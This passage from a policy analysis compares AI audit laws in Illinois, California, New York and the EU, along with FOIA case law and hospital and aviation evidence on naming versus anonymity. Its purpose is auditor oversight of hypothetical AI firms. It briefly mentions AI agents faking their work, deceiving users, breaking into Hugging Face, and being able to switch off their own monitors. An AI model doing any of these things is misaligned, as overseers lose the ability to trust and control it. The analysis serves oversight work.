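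The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying, much as patent courts do with source code. The act doesn't mention testing a model or interviewing staff, so an auditor that wants to do either may have to argue that "materials" covers it.

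The act protects certain safety staff who report a danger, but only if they tell the state, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. Telling the auditor doesn't qualify, so an engineer who told the auditor about Calder's second cluster would have to look for protection in another law.

The independence rules cover the relationship between the auditor and the company it audits. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Read literally, the rules would allow an auditor partly owned by Arden to audit Brook, though its report would have to describe how it manages conflicts of interest. The act also doesn't restrict where the auditor's staff work next. The report has to list everyone who took part in the audit, and a rival could use that list to recruit them unless the company has grounds to redact the names.

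Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

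These grounds are much narrower than OpenAI's right to cut anything non-public from the Hugging Face report. But an embarrassing fact can also be sensitive. Calder, for example, could reasonably argue that describing its unmonitored cluster would help an attacker.

Only the company and its auditor are sure to see the full report. State officials can ask for access, but the company may make the same redactions for them as for the public. Yet the act exempts any unredacted audit reports that officials hold from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected the state to obtain some. Failing to publish a compliant document is a violation, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. But it would be hard to prove that a redaction was improper without reading the missing passage.

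### California: rules for auditors, but no required audit

California's main frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to companies of the same size. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), they must publish a safety framework. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company that used no outside evaluators complies by reporting that. Companies also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. The grounds for redaction are the same as in Illinois.

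In September 2026 the state added two laws about auditors. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" to assess AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a voluntary framework. The law does give companies one reason to take part. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case.

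Designated organisations will report each year on their methods, funding and governance, but not on what they found at any company. When the agency develops its process for suspending or removing an organisation, it must consider lapses in cybersecurity. An auditor could therefore lose its designation over incidents like the two METR had in 2026. This should encourage auditors to invest in security, but it might also make them slower to disclose incidents.

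From 2029, the second law, CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires auditors to register with the state before they sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor must give the audited company a report on the results, including any material gaps in the auditor's access or evidence. The law doesn't require anyone to publish that report.

Two of its terms could make secrets harder to keep. The auditor must suggest ways to fix each fault, where appropriate, and such advice can give away another client's methods, though a careful auditor could probably use the words "where appropriate" to leave out a remedy it had learned at Arden. The auditor must also keep the evidence behind its results for at least ten years, so an auditor of four companies would hold a decade of material on all of them.

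California's AB 1405 has no general rule against auditors disclosing what they learn. A March 2026 version of the bill, summarised in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, still prohibited unauthorised disclosure. Licensed accountants must follow their profession's confidentiality rules, but with other auditors, companies will have to rely on contracts and trade secret law. Earlier drafts also barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, while the final text only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit.

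### New York and the EU

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and approved a negotiated rewrite in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a state office before operating a frontier model in New York, under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The statement identifies the company and is not an audit of its models.

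The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate those models and reduce the risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified outside evaluators test for each systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for a suitable evaluator and found none. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but it still has to meet the act's requirements.

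The code requires companies to give evaluators adequate access, information and time. A company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions without their permission. The company sends the EU's AI Office a detailed report on the model, along with any reports by outside evaluators. It publishes a summary if the public needs one to assess or reduce the risk, which can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards.

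The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model's API or source code. Article 78 of the act requires officials and others involved in applying the act to keep trade secrets confidential. Authorities may ask only for strictly necessary data and must delete it once they no longer need it. A consortium could adopt this rule in its contracts, although an auditor registered in California would still have to keep its evidence for ten years.

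| Law | Who audits | What the auditor may see | Who gets the full report | What becomes public | What the company may cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | An independent auditor hired by the company | All materials reasonably necessary, on the premises if the company insists | The company; officials may get only a redacted copy | A summary and the redacted report | Trade secrets; matters of cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything another law protects |
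| California SB 53 (in force) | Nobody has to | Not covered | No audit report; the state gets summaries of risks from internal use | The safety framework and a transparency report on each new model | As in Illinois |
| California SB 813 (criteria due by 2028) | A designated organisation, if a company hires one | Left to the contract | Left to the contract | The state's criteria; the organisation's report on its methods goes to the legislature | Nothing under this law; the organisation may redact its own report |
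| California AB 1405 (registration from 2029) | A registered auditor, if a company has a covered audit | Left to the contract | The audited company | The auditor's registration details | No audit report has to be published |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nobody has to | Not covered | No audit report | A safety framework and transparency reports | Probably much as in California |
| EU AI Act and its code | Evaluators hired by the company; the AI Office or its experts | Adequate access under the code; an API or source code if the AI Office demands it | The AI Office | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |

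### Promises and proposals

Six technology companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces embarrassment but no fine. It has had some effect, since OpenAI linked it to its November agreements with four outside assessors. However, the companies and assessors decided between themselves what the assessors could see and publish.

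The federal government also has a framework for reviewing advanced models with companies' consent. At a meeting in August 2026, officials told a handful of technology firms that they would not publish it, according to Semafor. Companies outside the meeting worried that they didn't know enough about the reviews to volunteer. Outsiders also can't tell what reviewers see, who receives their findings or whether every company gets the same terms. Any good reasons a government may have for hiding its test questions hardly apply to the rules on redaction.

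The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a bill in the House of Representatives and will have no force unless Congress passes it. In late November, Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements for frontier companies as proposals. If Congress adopts such requirements, Illinois could let companies follow them instead of its own rules, but only if the federal rules require independent audits at least about as strict as the state's.

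### Could these laws produce group findings?

The Illinois emergency management agency must send legislators and the governor a report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents by January 2029 and every year after. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a similar report starting in January 2027. Both reports come close to aggregate-only disclosure, but they rely on incidents reported by companies or members of the public, and no auditor checks whether companies have left any out.

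The reports may also contain very little, because the legal definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that greatly raises the risk of catastrophe. Goyal and colleagues point out that the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, the best-known AI incident of 2026, did not trigger California's reporting rule. It probably would not have triggered Illinois's rule either, since Illinois uses essentially the same definition.

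Removing names would do little to hide the company behind a qualifying incident, since a death caused by a frontier model would be in the news. Illinois will also publish a list of registered large developers, so readers will know which companies are in the group.

The Illinois agency could do better with powers it already has. From 2028 it will receive a redacted audit report from every large developer, and its yearly report may include any information it considers relevant to safety. For example, it could tell legislators which controls failed most often. It isn't required to do this, and its staff would have to compare audits done by different firms on companies that had made different promises.

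Arden, Brook, Calder and Dunne could make the comparison easier by forming a consortium, hiring one auditor, agreeing on definitions and using the same visits for the Illinois audit and a group report. A company also could not drop out silently, as METR's pilot allowed, because the law would still require it to give the state a report.

But each company would also have to publish its own report under its own name. If Dunne redacted its monitoring figure and the other three left theirs in, readers could calculate Dunne's figure from an exact group average. The auditor would therefore need to see all four redacted reports before deciding what to publish about the group.

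### Can the public request a confidential report?

A report that a company shows to officials may reach a competitor through a records request. Under the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can request an agency's records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. The most relevant exemption covers trade secrets and confidential "commercial or financial" information.

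One of the most important rulings on that exemption concerned INPO, the nuclear industry's private reviewer. INPO had voluntarily given safety reports to the regulator, the NRC, on condition that the NRC would not release them without INPO's consent. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked the NRC for the reports in 1984. Under a 1974 test, an agency could withhold commercial information if releasing it would probably make similar information harder to obtain in future or cause the provider substantial competitive harm.

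In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court kept that test for information companies must hand over but adopted one that was easier to meet for information they volunteer. An agency could withhold volunteered information if the provider would not customarily release it to the public. INPO never published its reports, so they stayed secret. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, dissented and objected that judges would no longer check whether the provider's secrecy was reasonable.

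The Supreme Court went further in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, wanted to know how much each shop in the country had taken in food stamps. The court rejected the requirement to show substantial competitive harm, even for information that companies have to provide. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It didn't decide whether the promise is necessary.

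Calder's private report would probably meet this standard if Calder had kept it secret and given it to a federal agency in return for a written promise of confidentiality. There is some doubt about whether safety data are "commercial". Courts treated INPO's reports as commercial, but in 2025 a federal appeals court in California ruled that companies' reports on the make-up of their workforces were not. A court might rule either way on a list of times agents deceived their users. Since 2016, agencies have also had to foresee some harm from disclosing a record before they withhold it, and courts disagree about what that means for business information.

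California exempts incident reports and companies' summaries of internal risk from public-records requests. Illinois exempts those too, along with unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers. But both states let officials pass incident reports to the federal government (for California, see Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). A state exemption doesn't bind a federal agency, so state officials should get a promise of confidentiality before they send anything. EU institutions can refuse to release documents if doing so would harm commercial interests or undermine an audit, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

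The Illinois exemption for audit reports covers only the audit that the act requires. If a consortium voluntarily gave the state Dunne's private report, it would have to rely on the general exemption for trade secrets and business information. The auditor could instead let officials read the report at its office without taking a copy, since records laws mostly cover documents that an agency holds. Any notes the officials took back with them could still have to be released under a records request.

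Because of the rulings that protect companies, people worried about a nearby reactor or about Dunne's monitoring can't count on FOIA to get them the details a public report leaves out.

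## What is lost when companies are not named?

A group average is of little use to an investor deciding which company to fund or a hospital choosing a model. A legislator can write a law that covers all four companies, but can't tell from an average which chief executive to summon to a hearing. Anonymity also lets Dunne avoid individual scrutiny, while Arden gets no credit for paying for the best monitoring.

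The case for anonymity is that companies disclose more, and sooner, when they aren't punished for it. Evidence on the effects of naming comes mostly from hospitals and aviation. It suggests that naming pushes weak performers to improve if they can't withhold their data, but can lead them to report much less if reporting is voluntary.

### Public and private reports in Wisconsin

In autumn 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers around Madison, Wisconsin, published a safety report card that ranked 24 hospitals by deaths and complications. A local newspaper carried it as an insert, and employers sent it to their workers' homes.

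Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, tested the report card's effect with an experiment. They randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals to get either a private report on their own performance or no report. About nine months later, they asked all the hospitals with usable data what they were doing to improve.

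Scores had varied most in maternity care. Hospitals on the public report card were using an average of 3.4 of seven possible ways to improve it, compared with 2.5 for those with private reports and 2.0 for those with no report. The gap was much wider among the 34 hospitals with poor maternity scores, where 88 per cent of those publicly rated were working to reduce bleeding after birth, compared with 27 per cent of those privately rated and 9 per cent of those with no report. The privately rated hospitals knew their own scores just as well, but most did not act on them.

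*Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) found that only one of the eight publicly rated hospitals with poor maternity scores still had a poor score two years after the report card. Among the other poor scorers, about two-thirds of those with private reports and almost as large a share of those with no report had not improved. But in a second analysis, which adjusted for hospital size and for differences in how much the scores varied, private reports worked about as well as public ones, and both worked better than no report. The publicly rated hospitals did better again only when the researchers left out one large hospital whose rating had fallen.

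Patients did not move to the better hospitals. Most doctors in the area practised at only one hospital, so switching hospitals usually meant switching doctors. But people who had seen the report card were still better at identifying the good hospitals two years later, and Hibbard and colleagues think that concern for reputation drove the improvements. AI customers can usually change models more easily than these patients could change hospitals, so a bad public result might reduce Dunne's sales as well as damage its reputation.

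The experiment has two weaknesses that matter for a consortium. The 24 hospitals with public reports were not a random sample. They all dealt with the same group of large buyers, who may already have made them attentive to quality. The private reports also contained less information than the public ones about how other hospitals had done. A consortium's private report would include the group average, so it might work better than the Wisconsin ones.

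A bigger difference is that the hospitals couldn't refuse to be scored. Their scores came from state records of patients' stays, which the Alliance could use even if a hospital disliked the result, as many did. Staff at the public hospitals rated the validity of the data 2.1 on average, on a scale of 1 to 5, and those at the lowest-scoring hospitals trusted it least. The Alliance could still use the state's records to score an angry hospital the following year, but Dunne could refuse to let the auditor back in.

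Some health care organisations volunteer to have their results published. The Wisconsin Collaborative for Healthcare Quality publishes comparisons using data that its members submit. *Embracing Accountability* (Greer, 2008) links their cooperation to the group's view of itself as a place for members to learn. According to the Commonwealth Fund, physician groups in the state improved on many of the published measures, including breast cancer screening, though they said they could act on only some. The collaborative is a counterexample to the claim that companies will share data only if they stay anonymous. But the groups that volunteered were probably fairly confident of their results, and a low screening rate is less embarrassing to a physician group than a log of AI agents faking their work would be to an AI company.

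### Report cards that hurt patients

Naming can also lead people to improve their figures in harmful ways. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published each hospital's and surgeon's death rate for heart bypass patients. A surgeon could lower that rate by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon examining a patient could find risks that weren't in the states' data.

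Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, studied elderly Americans who had a heart attack or a bypass between 1987 and 1994. To estimate the report cards' effect, they measured how care changed in the two states after the report cards began and subtracted the change in other states over the same years.

Bypass patients in the two states were healthier than before. Their hospital use in the year before the operation, which the researchers used as a measure of illness, fell by about 4 to 5 per cent relative to other states. Hospital use did not fall in this way among heart attack patients as a whole, so the most likely explanation is that surgeons were choosing healthier people. Surgeons did more bypasses overall, but the whole increase was among less ill patients.

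Sicker heart attack patients did worse. The share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 per cent, and their care cost more. The evidence on deaths is mixed, because the increase was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

Other researchers had credited New York's report card with a large fall in deaths after bypass surgery. Dranove and colleagues reply that those studies looked only at patients who had the operation, whose death rate would fall even if surgeons had merely turned the sickest away. They also found a benefit, since more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals. But their study covers only the first few years, and it assumes that without report cards, the two states that issued them would have followed the same trends as the other states.

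An AI auditor that published incident counts by name would create a similar temptation. Arden, with 40 incidents, would look eight times as bad as Dunne, with 5. The auditor could adjust for monitoring by dividing each count by the share of work the monitor covers, which gives about 42 for Arden and 20 for Dunne. This assumes that agents misbehave equally often when they are not monitored, and it ignores how much work each company gives them. Arden's easiest way to lower its published count would be to monitor less of that work. If it halved its coverage to 48 per cent, it could expect to find about 20 incidents instead of 40, with no change in its agents' behaviour.

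Monitoring coverage is safer to publish by name, because Dunne can raise it only by monitoring more of its agents' work. The auditor, not Dunne, would have to decide which agents count.

### When exposure dries up reports

The best evidence for anonymity comes from aviation. In 1997, freedom-of-information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of safety reports it had received. Airlines and other operators complained, and the accident investigators stopped giving the authority extra information. By 1998 the authority was receiving half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of its directors.

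In 2001, Denmark's parliament made reporting compulsory by law, prohibited the authority from disclosing the reports and barred prosecutions based on them. Reports of problems in flight then rose by more than 75 per cent, and the authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Because the law made three changes at once, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from confidentiality. The earlier fall is better evidence on that point, though it comes from one small country.

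The authority also used what it learned without exposing anyone. It publishes an anonymised report every year. When pilots' reports showed aircraft straying onto runways, its analysts traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at a single airport with a complicated layout. The authority ran a safety campaign, and according to Christensen, these incidents in private aviation fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006.

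Prosecution seems to reduce reporting much as exposure does. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off in Amsterdam because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three air traffic controllers to court, which found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Controllers' incident reports then fell by half, according to a FlightGlobal article by Moxon. More generally, Dekker and Laursen say that reports increase greatly when a system becomes confidential and drop sharply, or stop, when contributors face exposure.

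American figures suggest that confidentiality is only part of the explanation. Air traffic controllers sent 8,077 reports directly to NASA's long-established reporting system between 2001 and 2011. A newer programme run with their employer, the FAA, received 8,474 in 2010 alone, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. NASA's system was already confidential, so confidentiality can't account for the difference. Controllers may have responded more to their employer's encouragement and its promise not to discipline them for honest mistakes.

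All of this evidence is about pilots and controllers who feared for their jobs or their freedom. A company has lawyers and a publicity department, and an auditor with access to the company's raw logs depends less on confessions. The findings therefore apply best to things an auditor can learn only from people, such as a near miss that no log recorded. A consortium could promise never to identify Calder's engineers even if it named Calder. That would help, but Calder's managers would still have reason to discourage engineers from talking if the conversation could put the company in the news.

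### Naming companies from public documents

AI companies are already rated by name. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores the safety frameworks in which companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

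They also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 per cent by taking the best score any company achieved on each criterion. If Arden scores 80 and 20 on two equally weighted criteria and Brook scores 20 and 60, their averages are 50 and 40, but the ceiling is 70. A ceiling so far above the best company's score means companies could improve a lot by copying commitments their rivals have already made. Naming companies makes this argument more persuasive, because a company can hardly call a commitment impractical when a named competitor has adopted it.

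SaferAI doesn't need a company's permission to score it, so no company can withdraw or demand redactions. It also publishes quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, which lets readers check its judgements. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of each framework and found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. A group average could easily hide this if other companies had strengthened theirs. Rivals learn no secrets from the named results, because they can read the same documents.

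The ratings measure what companies have promised. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documents may not reflect actual practice and that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Calder could score well by promising to monitor every agent, even while its monitor missed a whole computing cluster.

A company can also rise in the ratings by writing a better document. Meta scored half as much as Google DeepMind in SaferAI's October 2024 ratings but overtook it in July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). DeepMind objected that the ratings left out some of its safety work. The objection may well be fair, but outsiders can't verify it without an auditor's access.

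An auditor with confidential access can still criticise a company by name. METR (2026) used non-public material to review Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research, and wrote in its original review that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic still gave desks in its offices to METR's staff that October. This is only one company, which had chosen to be reviewed, but it shows that public criticism doesn't always end the relationship.

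### Designs between full naming and anonymity

Anonymity mainly protects a company's reputation rather than its trade secrets. Publishing that Dunne failed the monitoring standard would give Brook a sales pitch but wouldn't reveal any technology. Brook could, however, copy the best monitor from a description of how it works, even if the description didn't name the company that built it. An opinion article in the Financial Express similarly distinguishes protecting technical details from protecting a company from embarrassment, and suggests that an independent security expert could decide what to withhold. An auditor can therefore sometimes name a company if it leaves out the technical details.

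| Design | What a rival learns | What the public gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming participants and those who withdrew | Who took part, and perhaps a leaver's figure if the auditor publishes exact totals | Which companies the findings cover, and which avoided them | Still no result for any one company |
| Named pass or fail on a minimum standard | Which side of the line each company is on | A basis for choosing a supplier | Companies may do just enough to pass |
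| Delayed naming | Each company's result, once it is old | A record of who was weak and who fixed the problem | Companies may hold back from the start |
| Full reports to a regulator | Nothing extra, unless the reports leak or officials have to release them | An official who can order a particular company to act | The public has to trust the official |
| A duty to name a company that leaves a grave danger uncorrected | That the company has a serious flaw, but not how it works | A warning when private pressure has failed | Somebody has to judge what counts as grave |

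Naming the participants would do the companies very little harm, and it would prevent them from leaving unnoticed, which METR's pilot allowed. Secure AI Now regards such unnoticed departures as a limit of voluntary cooperation, which Congress could remove by making assessments compulsory. Until then, the auditor could write a naming requirement into its contracts. It should also list the companies that declined an invitation, because otherwise Dunne could avoid being listed as having left by never joining. If the deadline for leaving falls before the private reports go out, a withdrawal reveals less about what the auditor found.

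A named pass or fail would help the hospital more. If the standard required monitors to cover at least 80 per cent of agents' work, Arden and Brook would pass and Calder and Dunne would fail. The hospital could then avoid Calder and Dunne, though it couldn't tell that Calder, at 71 per cent, had nearly passed and that Dunne had fallen far short.

The auditor shouldn't also publish the exact average of 70, because anyone could then calculate that the four figures add up to 280. Brook knows that its own figure is 88 and that Arden's is between 80 and 100, so it could work out that Calder's and Dunne's figures add up to between 92 and 112.

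The choice of standard matters as much as the result. If the standard were 60 per cent, Calder would pass despite its missing cluster. An outside body should choose the standard, because the members would be tempted to ask for an easy one and competition law gives them another reason not to set it together. Arden might also cut its coverage from 96 per cent to 81, since customers would no longer see the difference.

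Naming companies after a delay gives them time to fix problems first. Hibbard and colleagues suggested that hospitals might react less angrily if they got a private round of results before a public one. The auditor could tell Calder in January that its monitor covered 71 per cent, measure again in July, and publish both results under Calder's name in the autumn, so that Calder gets credit for the repair. But a company that expects to be named in the autumn has a reason to be guarded in January, so delay works best for figures that the auditor can check in the logs. The auditor shouldn't shorten the delay or add names halfway through, because companies would be less candid if they couldn't rely on its promises.

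Sending full reports to a regulator follows the Danish example, in which the authority saw everything and the public got an anonymised summary. Danish law required people to report and protected them when they did. A comparable rule for AI might spare a company a fine if it showed the auditor a gap and fixed it by a deadline, but penalise a company that hid one. Without that protection, a report to a regulator with the power to fine Dunne could worry the company as much as publication would. The American state laws on frontier AI contain no such rule, and none of them guarantees officials an unredacted audit report.

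The evidence best supports a duty to name a company that ignores a grave danger. This puts public pressure on the company that most needs it, while a company that admits a problem and fixes it stays anonymous. Companies therefore have much less reason to hide things than if the auditor named everyone. Suppose the auditor finds that Dunne's agents can switch off their own monitor. It could give Dunne 30 days to fix the fault. If Dunne didn't fix it, the auditor could inform the regulator, then publish a statement that Dunne has a serious uncorrected fault in its monitoring, without explaining how to exploit it.

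The contract would have to give the auditor this right before the first visit, because Dunne would be unlikely to agree to it afterwards. Even then, an auditor that hopes to be invited back may convince itself that the danger isn't grave enough to use the right. The decision would be safer with a small panel whose members don't depend on any AI company for access or income.
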